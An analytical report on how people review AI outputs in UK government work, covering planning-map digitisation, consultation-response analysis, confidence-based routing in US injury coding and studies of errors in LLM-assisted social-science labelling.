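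The publicity around the launch was less careful. The government's press release, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, gives the expected saving of 255 hours per council without mentioning the low confidence in that estimate. A post on the ministry's blog, MHCLG Digital's *Extract is here* (2026), compares up to two hours of manual work with two minutes using Extract, but Extract produces only a draft in that time. The post also says that around two-thirds of cases needed only minor edits, "with all outputs reviewed by planning officers". The two-thirds figure comes from i.AI's comparison of unreviewed drafts with existing records, but a reader could easily conclude that officers had reviewed the records and counted the edits.

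### The finished records

i.AI measured the quality of the drafts. Neither its evaluation nor the ministry's posts about Extract report any test of the records after officers had corrected them. Yet in MHCLG Digital's *Extract* (2026), published before the launch, the ministry calls the reviewed data "verified" and expects people to rely on it when making decisions.

Officers probably catch the worst errors, such as a boundary in the wrong town. Smaller errors are more worrying because the officer starts from a plausible shape and has to notice that it is slightly off. On an Article 4 direction for land at a farm in Upper Beeding, Extract drew the right shape but squashed it a little and put it slightly out of place. On a tree preservation order from Taverham, it merged two separate groups of trees into one. Both drafts counted as good. Anchoring, or fatigue after a long run of good drafts,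 could lead an officer to accept errors of this size. The officer can mark an element as complete with one click, however closely they have looked at it.

Even a low rate of missed errors would let many bad maps through. About 165,000 documents are not yet on the national platform. If a third of their drafts are poor and officers miss one in 20 of those, about 2,750 bad maps will get through. The one-in-20 rate is invented for this example, and nobody has published a real one.

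Many people will rely on these maps: the national platform had nearly 7,000 users in March 2026, and other planning software draws on its data. A homeowner whose house falls just outside a misplaced boundary may start work without the permission the law requires. *Will AI really speed up planning applications?* (2026), by the architecture firm Urbanist Architecture, warns that a missing entry doesn't prove that no restriction exists, and advises people to check the source documents as well. The government plans to require councils to publish key planning documents as open data by the end of 2027, which could tempt a council with a large backlog to rush the reviews.

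To test the reviewed records, officers who haven't seen Extract's drafts could digitise 200 of the same documents by hand, and evaluators could compare the two sets of records. At an hour each, this would take 200 hours, less than i.AI expects Extract to save an average council. If two officers digitised some of the documents separately, evaluators could also measure how much officers differ from each other. Evaluators could plant a few errors in drafts to see how many the reviewers find.

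The lack of such a test is not a good reason to stop using Extract. The manual records have many gaps, and the national platform currently has no record of most tree preservation orders. A record that puts a tree slightly in the wrong place is often more useful than no record, especially if the user can open the original order next to it. But calling the data verified discourages people from checking the original.

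### From data to an initial assessment

Planning officers consult these restrictions when they decide applications, and the ministry is now testing an AI tool for that work as well. The tool, PlanAssist, began as the Augmented Planning Decisions prototype and deals with householder applications for work such as loft conversions and extensions. Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and the British AI company Faculty are developing it under an £8.2 million contract.

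PlanAssist checks that the applicant has sent all the documents, looks up restrictions such as protected trees, compares the proposal with local and national policies and searches for neighbours' objections. It then drafts a report with references. According to Faculty's *How we’re building AI to help fix the English planning system*, the tool recommends accepting the application, accepting it with conditions or declining it. The officer can open each analysis to see the information behind it and amend or overrule the recommendation. On the ten-level scale of automation, this is about level 4.

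Reviewing such a draft is harder than reviewing a map. An officer can compare a traced boundary with the original, but no document can settle whether an extension would loom over the house next door. The ministry promises in MHCLG Digital's *Using AI to support planning decisions* (2026) that officers will still make these judgements. But they will make them after reading a recommendation, so anchoring is a risk here too.

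The latest results come from trials in Barnet, Camden and Dorset. The tool cut assessment times by up to 58%, according to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Speeding up planning decisions with AI* (Larter and Thacker, 2026). Officers approved more than 70% of its reports without changes, according to *Un 58 % menos de tiempo y más del 70 %*, an article on the Spanish news site OKDIARIO. The same article notes that the announcements omit how many applications the trials covered, how the time was measured and how many mistakes the tool made. They also describe the 58% as a maximum in one place and an average in another.

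The 58% refers to the officer's work on the assessment. Applicants also wait for consultation replies, revised drawings and final approval, so their waiting time won't fall by the same proportion. The government wants to cut the wait from eight weeks to four.

The share of reports approved unchanged is weak evidence of quality, because it would be high if the reports were good or if officers had stopped reading them closely. i.AI's test of Extract had limits, but it did compare the drafts with records that people had made independently. The developers of PlanAssist could run a similar test by having officers assess some applications without seeing the tool's reports, then comparing the officers' conclusions with the tool's.

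In June the ministry said any expansion would depend on the evidence from the trials. It has since added 12 councils for a 12-month phase with live applications, and it hopes to offer the tool to all of England by the end of 2027. A qualified officer will have to review every assessment, and councils will be free not to use the tool.

The ministry also names this prototype among the tools that Extract's data could support. If PlanAssist looks up restrictions in that data, an error that one officer missed in a digitised record can cause its report to leave out a protected tree. A second officer reading the report would notice only if they already knew about the tree or searched the council's own files.

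## Public consultations: reviewing the themes and sampling the responses

Before a UK government department changes a policy, such as the rules for booking driving tests, it often asks the public for comments. Many of the questions let people answer in their own words. Analysts then work out which points people raised and how common each was, and officials use the results when they decide on the policy.

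Unlike officers using Extract, consultation analysts have no definite answer to check a result against, because sensible people disagree about which points a response makes. There may also be too many responses for anyone to read. A tool's designers therefore have to decide which part of the work people will review.

Two UK tools for analysing consultation responses take different approaches. The Department for Transport built its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute and has used it on about 200,000 responses, according to the department's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025). The other tool, Consult, comes from the Incubator for AI (i.AI), the team behind Extract. It is still being tested on a small number of live consultations, and i.AI's *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking* gives 2027 as the date for a wider roll-out.

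### Finding the themes and assigning them

Researchers who analyse answers by hand first read a sample, often 100 to 200, and list the recurring points, which they call themes. They then read the remaining answers and mark the themes in each one. An answer can contain several themes. Both tools keep these two stages but use language models for most of the work.

In CAT's first stage, a model goes through all answers several times, in a different random order each time, and proposes themes. Further model calls merge duplicate themes into a single list. CAT also lists "golden insights", points that few people raised but that could matter for policy. In the second stage, several models each check whether a listed theme appears in an answer, and CAT assigns the theme if most of them find it.

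In the second stage, the model can assign only the themes on the list. Suppose a council asks about closing a bus station, and 80 of the 1,000 answers mention feeling unsafe at the replacement stop after dark. If the list has no theme for safety, the model has to leave those answers without a theme or put them under a similar one, such as street lighting. The results will then show no concerns about safety, however carefully the model assigns the other themes.

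Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, tested Consult on a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The label "Other" was for answers that gave a reason not on the list. Reviewers used it 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given", which was wrong because the person had given a reason.

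The reviewers added "Other" to 14% of responses. They later found that Consult's longer first list had included most of the missing themes, which were lost when Consult condensed the list or when the reviewers edited it. People who review themes can therefore also lose them. The reviewers concluded that they should have trusted the original list more.

### What the reviewers look at

Users must review CAT's list of themes. They read a random sample of answers alongside the list and can remove, reword, merge, split or add themes. The review takes one to five hours per 100 answers. Checking which themes CAT assigned to which answers is optional, although officials also read some answers when they choose quotations for the final report.

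The Department for Transport justifies this choice by pointing out that people decide for themselves whether to respond to a consultation, so the share of respondents who hold a view doesn't show how common it is among the public. A point that few people raise may also deserve more weight than a popular one. In its guidance, the department therefore prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to exact percentages. If nobody relies on the exact counts, assigning a few responses to the wrong theme does little harm, but missing a theme can keep a point from reaching the people who decide.

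Consult's users also approve the themes, but they see different material. The Scottish officials read Consult's short list, its longer list and example answers for each theme (three at first, later ten). Examples help a reviewer judge whether a theme on the list is real. They are less useful for finding a missing theme, because each example belongs to a theme that Consult has already found, whereas CAT's random sample can contain an answer that fits nothing on the list.

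In the published tests of Consult, people also checked the themes it assigned to each answer. The reviewer sees an answer with Consult's themes already ticked and changes any that seem wrong. In Scotland, six reviewers divided up the answers and checked every one. They wanted to check fewer in future, but said they would need more confidence in the assignments first.

The next large test used a sample. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes how 125 people checked 87,738 answers to a consultation on health and disability benefits. The Department for Work and Pensions wanted to know whether it could rely on Consult for the full set. After the consultation closed, reviewers checked another 200 answers to each of the 17 questions. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's official transparency record for the tool, *Consult*, states that civil servants are expected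 to quality-assure the results but does not specify how many assignments they should check.

Checking assignments can also reveal gaps in the themes. In the benefits test, reviewers marked 4.5% of answers "None of the above", meaning the answer made a relevant point that wasn't on the list of themes. The rate was almost the same for people who reported a disability (4.41%) and people who didn't (4.39%). This is reassuring for a consultation on disability benefits, because the list could have missed points made mainly by disabled people.

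### How many answers to read

CAT's reviewers also need to know how many answers to read. To help them, the department simulated 200,000 reviews of imaginary consultations, recorded how often a random sample included at least 95% of the themes, and used the results to build a calculator. In the department's example, which has 5,000 answers and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of the answers, the suggested sample is 120 answers.

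A short calculation gives a similar result. The chance that a randomly chosen answer lacks a particular 5% theme is 0.95, so the chance that all 120 answers lack it is 0.95¹²⁰, or about 0.2%. If the themes occur independently of each other, the chance that the sample contains all 15 is

(1 − 0.95¹²⁰)¹⁵ ≈ 0.97.

The chance of missing at least one of the 15 themes is at most 15 × 0.2%, or about 3%, whether or not the themes occur independently. A sample of 120 would work almost as well for 50,000 answers as for 5,000.

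The frequency of the themes makes a large difference.

| Share of answers containing each theme | Chance that 120 answers include one particular theme | Chance that they include all 15 | Answers needed for a 95% chance of all 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.8% | 97% | 111 |
| 2% | 91% | 25% | 282 |
| 1% | 70% | 0.5% | 566 |

If a theme appears in 1% of 5,000 answers, 50 people raised it, but a random sample of 120 answers has a 30% chance of missing it. A reviewer would have to read 299 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The department took the 5% threshold from the research company Savanta and acknowledges that the result is sensitive to it. CAT's separate search for golden insights is meant to cover rarer points, but the random sample is a weak check on whether that search has missed any.

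The calculation also assumes that the reviewer notices a theme the first time it appears. If the reviewer has a 50% chance of missing each mention, a theme in 5% of answers is as hard to find as one in 2.5%, and the chance of finding all 15 themes in 120 answers falls from 97% to 48%. Someone reading quickly with CAT's list to hand could easily miss that many mentions.

However, the reviewer only has to find the themes that CAT missed. If CAT missed four themes, a sample of 120 answers will include all four about 99% of the time if each appears in 5% of answers, but only 24% of the time if each appears in 1%. Themes that a tool misses are probably rarer than most, so the 5% assumption may be too optimistic.

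The department treats the calculator's number as a starting point. If reviewers find a theme that CAT missed, they keep reading until new answers stop producing new themes, which researchers call saturation. The department describes this as Bayesian updating (revising an initial estimate as evidence comes in), but reviewers use their judgement to decide when to stop rather than calculating it. They could use a simple rule, such as stopping after 60 answers in a row with no new theme. A theme present in 5% of answers would be absent from such a run only about 5% of the time. If a consultation has fewer than 50 responses, reviewers read them all.

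### Blind and non-blind results

The Department for Transport tested CAT in two ways. In the blind test, people analysed the answers to 11 questions without seeing CAT's output. In the live pilots, reviewers started from CAT's output and changed whatever they disagreed with, and the department treated their corrected version as the right answer.

| | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Themes: recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
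| Themes: precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Assignments: recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Assignments: precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Assignments: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In the blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found. A language model decided which themes matched, and it makes mistakes, with an F1 of about 0.8 in the developers' tests. For the assignments, CAT used the researchers' list of themes, so its assignment score of 0.75 doesn't account for themes missed in the first stage. If CAT finds 75% of the themes and then 90% of the places where each one appears, it finds roughly 68% (0.75 × 0.90) of what people found. The true figure is probably higher, because the themes it misses are likely to be the rarer ones.

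Anchoring may explain part of the gap between the two columns, which is largest for precision. When people worked alone, half of CAT's themes matched none of theirs. Reviewers who saw CAT's themes first kept about nine in ten, even though the department counted a changed title as an error. In the assignments, reviewers also seldom removed a theme that CAT had ticked, while people working alone often hadn't marked it.

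CAT may also have found real points that people working alone had overlooked, in which case the reviewers were right to keep them. The department's test can't distinguish this from anchoring. The department says the unmatched themes in the blind test may be points that the analysts missed, points too minor for them to list, or points that the model invented.

Crowd-workers coded the answers to eight of the 11 blind questions, and the department's researchers coded the other three. CAT's assignment F1 averaged 0.72 against the crowd-workers and 0.82 against the researchers, so the quality of the reference data may account for some of the gap. The live pilots also used different questions and reviewers, and the developers improved CAT between pilots.

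The Integrated National Transport Strategy offers the closest comparison between the two tests, because both used questions from that exercise. In the blind test, CAT's theme recall averaged 0.75 and its precision 0.60 over three questions. In the live pilot, recall was 0.84 and precision 0.89 over 19 questions. A large gap in precision therefore remains even within one exercise. But the tests used different sets of questions and matched themes differently, so the gap doesn't measure how much anchoring contributed. The department could measure that by randomly assigning reviewers to two groups, giving both the same answers, and showing CAT's output to only one group.

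In the live pilots, CAT had perfect theme recall on a consultation about driving test bookings and on an exercise about net zero ports, which means that reviewers added no new themes to either. The ports result is much better evidence that the list of themes was complete, because the team read all of the roughly 34 answers to each ports question but only a sample of the roughly 25,600 answers to each driving test question.

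### How often people agree

People who analyse the same answers separately often disagree. In an early test of Consult, two policy advisers each labelled 200 answers to each of three questions, and DSIT found that they chose the same themes 62% of the time. A senior adviser then supplied reference labels. The two advisers matched these 70% to 73% of the time, while Consult, running on the now outdated model GPT-4o, matched them 62% of the time. The advisers also made procedural errors in 29 of 1,200 responses, such as skipping an answer or putting a label in the wrong place.

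Simple percentages can overstate agreement, as accuracy did for the flood reports. Most answers contain only one or two themes, so two people count as agreeing on every theme that neither of them assigned. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, with 0 meaning no better than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. In CAT's blind test, raw agreement with people was 93%, but kappa was 0.71.

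The evaluations include several cases where people can be compared both with the tool and with each other.

| Test | Did reviewers start from the tool's output? | Measure | Tool and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT, one transport strategy question | No | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| CAT, eight questions coded by crowd-workers | No | Kappa | 0.37–0.56 | 0.34–0.54 |
| CAT, survey of Kharkiv residents | Yes | Kappa | 0.92 | 0.75 |
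| Consult, benefits consultation | Yes | F1 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

CAT did clearly better only where reviewers started from its output. When people worked alone, CAT did about as well as the crowd-workers and worse than the department's own researchers. The first and third rows are based on only 50 answers each, so each is weak evidence on its own.

The AI can appear to agree with reviewers more than they agree with each other even when the reviewers change its labels at random. Suppose two reviewers start from the same AI labels, and each changes the labels on a random 20% of answers. Each reviewer then matches the AI on 80% of answers. The reviewers match each other on the 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, of answers that neither has changed, plus the few where both happen to make the same change.

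The main finding of the benefits test was that Consult's assignments were closer to the reviewers' than the reviewers' were to each other, but the two scores come from different phases. The Incubator for AI measured agreement between people in the first phase and agreement with Consult in the second, after policy experts had given more feedback on the themes. For answers that came through an outside campaign, Consult scored between 0.42 and 0.46 in the first phase, slightly below the 0.48 between two people, and about 0.86 in the second. Because scores can change this much between phases, the benefits test can't show that Consult is more consistent than a second person.

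People may show the same effect when they check each other's work. Two of the department's researchers coded 50 answers separately and reached a kappa of 0.77. On two other questions, one researcher coded all the answers and the other reviewed 10% of them, and their agreement score was 0.99. Those questions may have been easier, since CAT also did better on them, but reviewing a colleague's codes is a less demanding test than coding the answers separately.

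### Near-certainty on wrong answers

Reviewers could concentrate on doubtful assignments if a tool could flag them, but in the Department for Transport's test of CAT, the language model's probabilities did not separate wrong assignments from right ones. A language model calculates a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that it might produce next. For every true-or-false assignment in the test, the probability of the model's chosen answer was close to 100%, even when human reviewers considered that answer wrong. The department had expected lower probabilities when CAT assigned a theme wrongly.

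The probability measures how likely the model is to produce the word "True" after a given prompt, not how likely the theme is to be in the answer. If a model misreads a sarcastic comment as praise, it can still give "True" a probability close to 100%. A rule that sent every assignment below 90% to a person would send almost none. The result applies to CAT's models and prompts. Other models and prompts may behave differently, but a designer should test these probabilities before relying on them.

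The department suggests looking instead at where CAT's models disagree, though it hasn't tested this yet. This could help with ambiguous answers but, as with repeated drafts from Extract, not where all the models make the same mistake.

CAT gives users a 95% confidence interval for the share of answers that contain each theme. It calculates the interval by drawing 1,000 random resamples from the analysed answers and measuring how much the share varies. The interval reflects how the result might change with a different set of respondents, but not errors in assigning the themes. With 25,600 answers, a theme found in 20% of them would have an interval of about 19.5% to 20.5%, even if many of the assignments were wrong. An official could easily mistake such a narrow interval for evidence that the themes were assigned accurately.

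Errors in the assignments can also change the ranking of themes, especially if they are concentrated in one theme. On one question in the Scottish consultation, Consult assigned 318 answers to its most common theme and 277 to the next. After the review, the first had 250 and the second 329. More than half of the removals on that question came from the first theme. Makinson and colleagues call the overall effect on the rankings negligible, and most themes moved by less than one place on average, but a report based on the unreviewed results would have named the wrong theme as the most common on this question.

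The department is right to put the themes first, but it should also require a small check of the assignments. CAT's F1 in the blind test ranged from 0.62 to 0.90 depending on the question, and a user can't tell from the model's own probabilities where a new question falls in that range. Checking 100 answers at a minute each would take a researcher less than two hours, and the department estimates that CAT has saved about 15,000 hours so far. The researcher should code the answers before seeing CAT's assignments, to avoid anchoring. The next case covers the separate calculation of how many answers are needed for a reliable error rate.

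### 22 hours for 50,000 responses

The best-known figures for Consult come from the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales in 2025. The UK government press release *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that Consult sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results.

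Twenty-two hours is 79,200 seconds, or about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. The Independent Water Commission (2025) explains in its summary of responses that they checked a sample, but doesn't give its size. The median review took 23 seconds per answer in the Scottish test and 19 seconds in the benefits test. At that pace, 22 hours would cover roughly 3,400 to 4,200 answers, and probably fewer, because some long answers take much more time than the median.

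Of the 50,114 responses, about 48,300 came through campaigns run by groups such as Surfers Against Sewage and 38 Degrees, and about 1,770 came directly from individuals and organisations. Where a campaign's survey used the same questions as the Commission's, the Commission added the answers to its main analysis. It considered about 4,100 responses from two other campaigns separately because they didn't follow its questionnaire.

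The Commission's policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities that didn't fit the questionnaire. This was a sensible use of their time because the submissions contained a lot of extra evidence. But a random sample of 120 responses from the whole set would include only about four that came in directly, so it could easily miss a point that mattered to those respondents. Reviewers can avoid this by sampling each group separately.

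The press release also compares Consult with two groups of experts. Consult agreed with "one or both" of them almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. These figures measure different things, because Consult had two chances to match someone and each group had only one. For example, a third group of people that agreed with each of the others 55% of the time, and with both at once 40% of the time, would score 55 + 55 − 40 = 70% on Consult's test.

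The published figures put a limit on Consult's average agreement with a single group. If agreement means choosing exactly the same themes, Consult can match both groups only when they match each other, which is at most 55% of the time. Its average agreement with one group is then at most

(83% + 55%) / 2 = 69%.

The gap is therefore at most 14 percentage points, not 28. The F1 scores in the same press release make a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 against one group and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. If the experts started from Consult's labels, as reviewers did in the Scottish and benefits tests, part of this smaller lead could arise because both groups were editing the same labels.

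The Commission published exact percentages for the themes, which the Department for Transport's guidance advises against. In one set of 361 answers about what people wanted from the water system, the third, fourth and fifth most common themes appeared in 11%, 10% and 9% of answers. Each share is about four answers from the next, so assigning a few answers to the wrong theme could change the order.

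### Local plans

Councils face the same problem when they consult residents about a local plan, which sets out where building can take place. Greater Cambridge's planning service and the University of Liverpool developed a separate tool, PlanAI. In the first trial, it cut the time needed to analyse a set of responses from about 18.5 hours to 16 minutes. Five more planning authorities then tried it and cut their analysis time by around 90%, according to MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026).

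These savings apply to one part of the process. Some authorities spent two to three weeks removing personal details, formatting the data and rerunning the tool until they could use the results. In Greenwich, the tool linked some comments to the wrong policies, partly because the policies overlapped. Some of the early reports also did not show which issues had attracted many comments and which only a few. MHCLG advises planning officers to treat the output as a first draft and set aside time to check it. The pilots show that the tool is fast, but MHCLG gives no error rates for them.

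Greater Cambridge also let people opt out of having AI summarise their responses. About 5% did so in its latest consultation, and officers analysed those responses by hand. The same officers could have measured the tool's errors by coding a random sample of the other 95% without seeing its output.

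## Automatic coding of text records: which ones people check

The probabilities from CAT's language models didn't indicate which assignments were wrong, so analysts couldn't use them to decide what to check. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) does use scores of this kind to divide the work in its Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Employers describe injuries in their own words, and the bureau turns each description into standard codes that it can count. A model assigns a code if its confidence is above a preset threshold, and staff code the rest.

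The survey collects over 200,000 descriptions a year, according to *OSS in the Federal Statistical System* (Oh, 2024). In one example, a sanitation worker slipped while mopping a gym floor, fell and fractured an arm. The record gets codes for the occupation (janitor), the nature of the injury (fracture), the part of the body (arm), the event (a fall) and the source, which is the object that caused the harm (the floor). A sixth code covers a secondary source, if there is one.

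Staff assigned every code until the 2014 survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* (2025) shows that the model's share has grown since then, though not steadily.

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event | Average of all six codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% | 85% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% | 66% |
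| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 93% | 92% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% | 81% |

In 2020 the bureau sent every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to staff, because the model had not been trained on such cases. In 2023 it adopted a new classification of injuries. The share of cases coded automatically fell that year for all five injury codes but rose for occupation, which has a separate classification, so the new injury classification probably caused the fall.

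### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, the bureau needs records with codes it can trust. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) describes how the bureau took 1,000 random cases from 2011 and gave each to three coding experts in different regions. The experts couldn't see the original codes or discuss the cases, and the national office settled their disagreements. The bureau used the resulting codes to evaluate both its staff and the model.

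Measure explains in *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses* that the bureau can then try every threshold from 0 to 100%. At each one, it uses the model's codes for records above the threshold and the staff's codes for the rest, then compares the combined set with the experts' codes. The best threshold is the one that gives the highest overall quality.

This procedure allows for human error. If the model is right on 60% of the records that it scores at about 60%, but staff would get only half of them right, handing those records to staff makes the data worse. Records that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. For example, the job title "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes.

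The bureau's staff were less accurate than the model, even though the manual process included automatic consistency checks and reviews at state and national level.

| Code | Manual process | Earlier statistical model | Neural network (2017) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | none | 85.0% |

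The neural network made an estimated 39% fewer errors than the manual process across all six codes, even though it was trained on about 1.2 million cases that the same workforce had coded or reviewed. A model can be more accurate than the people who coded its training data because individual errors tend to cancel out over so many cases, but it will still learn a mistake that most coders share.

Some of the errors are also matters of opinion, since pairs of experts gave the same code only 70.4% of the time before the national office intervened. The comparison also predates the bureau's switch to a newer type of model in 2021. The bureau's public account of the system gives the share of codes the model assigns, but not the share of those that are wrong.

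### Coverage and selective risk

Other organisations can use the same approach, known as routing by confidence, on any task where a model labels records one at a time.

1. The model gives each record a label and a confidence score.
2. The system accepts the label if the score is above the threshold.
3. A person labels the remaining records.
4. People check a random sample of the accepted records to measure how many are wrong.

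Coverage is the share of records that the system accepts, and selective risk is the share of accepted records that are coded wrongly. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) traces the underlying idea, a classifier that may abstain, to work by Chow in 1970.

Suppose people have checked the model's labels on 1,000 records and found 100 errors. They can then calculate what each threshold would have done.

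| Threshold | Coverage | Records for staff | Wrong labels accepted | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50% | 500 | 5 | 1.0% |
| 0.85 | 75% | 250 | 20 | 2.7% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 100 | 50 | 5.6% |
| None | 100% | 0 | 100 | 10.0% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.85 gives staff 250 fewer records to check but lets through 15 more errors. Lowering it again to 0.70 spares them only another 150 records and lets through another 30 errors.

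Selective risk leaves out the mistakes that staff make. At a threshold of 0.85, staff receive 250 of the harder records. If they get 80% of them right, they add 50 errors to the 20 that the system accepted, and the finished data set has an error rate of 7%, compared with a selective risk of 2.7%.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that the accuracy of accepted records means little without the coverage (the share of records accepted), because a system can score well by accepting only the easiest cases. It also recommends choosing the threshold on one set of checked records and testing it once on another. The threshold that performs best on one sample does so partly by chance, so its error rate will tend to be higher on new records.

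Two models with the same accuracy can need different amounts of checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on questions about patient records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

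This is probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Neither result would justify letting the agents work without human review, because a 76% target still allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong.

### When the scores mislead

Scores are well calibrated if they match how often the model is right, so that about 90% of labels scored 0.9 are correct. Measure reports that the bureau's model came close. Many models don't, and the way their scores are off matters.

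Some models give scores that are too high, though labels with higher scores are still more likely to be right. If a model is right on only 90% of the labels it scores at 0.99, a designer who trusts the scores will accept ten times as many errors as expected. Checking a sample reveals the problem, and the designer can then raise the threshold or adjust the scores to match the measured accuracy.

If wrong labels score as high as right ones, as in CAT, no threshold will separate them. Raising it sends more records to people without making the accepted labels more accurate. A better score can reduce the number of records people need to check. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) describes a system that either committed to a label or sent the case to a person. With the language model's own probability as the score, it could accept almost no cases if 95% of the accepted labels had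 to be right. With a calibrated score built from other signals, it could accept 57.5% of cases if 90% had to be right and 42% at the 95% standard, which still left more than half the cases to people.

A well-calibrated model can also become poorly calibrated when the records change. A model trained on injury records from before 2020 might have coded a Covid infection as some other illness and given that code a high confidence score. The bureau avoided this by looking for two words in the records, regardless of the confidence score. It could do so because the pandemic was common knowledge, but people can't write such a rule for a change they haven't noticed.

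### Wrong labels and wrong conclusions

Researchers increasingly use language models to label thousands of texts, then run statistical tests on the labels. They might test whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. Even in such a large set, a few wrong labels can change the answer.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often this happens. They took 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science data sets that already had correct labels, mostly from people. Eighteen language models labelled the same texts, with several versions of the instructions for each task, and produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the correct labels and again with each set of model labels.

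With labels from GPT-4o, the best of the models, the tests found a difference in 26.3% of cases where the reference labels showed none. Where the reference labels did show a difference, the model's labels missed it in 31.7% of cases and reversed its direction in 4.3%. The overall risk of a wrong conclusion gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference:

(26.3% + 31.7% + 4.3%) / 2 ≈ 31%.

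Labels from the smallest models led to wrong conclusions about 50% of the time, hardly better than random labels at 53%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by about 40% on average.

Part of this risk comes from how Baumann and colleagues count errors. They count a wrong conclusion even when the reference labels give a result just short of statistical significance and the model's labels give one just past it. A second team of careful people might also have got a significant result. The error rate was highest near the significance threshold, at close to 70%, but it was also high for clear-cut results, and the estimates were largely stable when Baumann and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the reference results.

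Accurate labels did not guarantee a correct conclusion. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows how this can happen, using a simulation of 10,000 patients, some of whom took a new drug that made a side effect more likely. Three simulated labellers read the patients' notes to find the side effect.

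| How the simulated labeller goes wrong | Accuracy | Estimated effect of the drug (true value 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gets a random 15% of labels wrong | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in treated patients, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in treated patients, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The labeller with the most errors gave the best estimate, because its errors were equally common in both groups. The second labeller made the drug look much safer than it was. Someone who knew only the three accuracy figures would have chosen one of the other two labellers over the one that gave the best estimate.

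Yang and Wang found the same problem in published research. In a trial of a reading programme for young children, the effect on pupils' writing was 0.44 using human graders' scores, but between 0.19 and 0.35 using scores from eight language models. In a study of Russian state television, human labels showed that broadcasts linked officials more with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models showed the opposite. The human labels in this study came from crowdworkers, who also make many mistakes, so it is less clear that the models were wrong.

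The direction of the errors depends on the model. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes how a lenient model can make an online community look safer than it is, and how a model that prefers neutral labels can make public opinion look less divided than it is. Researchers who change models halfway through a project could reverse their finding without noticing.

Someone could also produce a false result on purpose by choosing among models and instructions. With those in their study, Baumann and colleagues could get a significant result for 94.4% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference. They recommend that researchers register their choice of model and instructions in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering the analysis for the next model released, since nobody can have tried it yet.

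### What a few hundred human labels repaired

Baumann and colleagues also tested what researchers can do with a limited number of human labels. The simplest approach was to throw away the model's labels and use only the human ones. With 100 human labels, the rate of false positives (differences that aren't real) fell to about 10%. With 1,000, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion fell to about 20%, lower on average than with any method that used a model.

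Replacing the model's labels with human ones where available, and keeping the model's labels for the rest, helped very little. False positives stayed at 30% to 38%. This is the most natural way to use checked records, and routing by confidence does the same thing, so the result is a concern for anyone who plans to run statistics on data from such a workflow.

Methods that use the human labels to estimate and remove the model's error produced fewer false positives. One brought them down to the usual 5% with as few as 100 human labels. But this correction also increased missed differences by up to 60 percentage points.

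### Newer models

The models in that study date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones label texts better. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated labelling tasks from 14 political science papers with 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The three researchers, all doctoral students, labelled the same 100 texts per paper from the same written instructions, without discussing them.

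They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and every model except the oldest scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. On the other seven, people's average agreement was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also disagreed with each other mainly on the texts people disagreed on.

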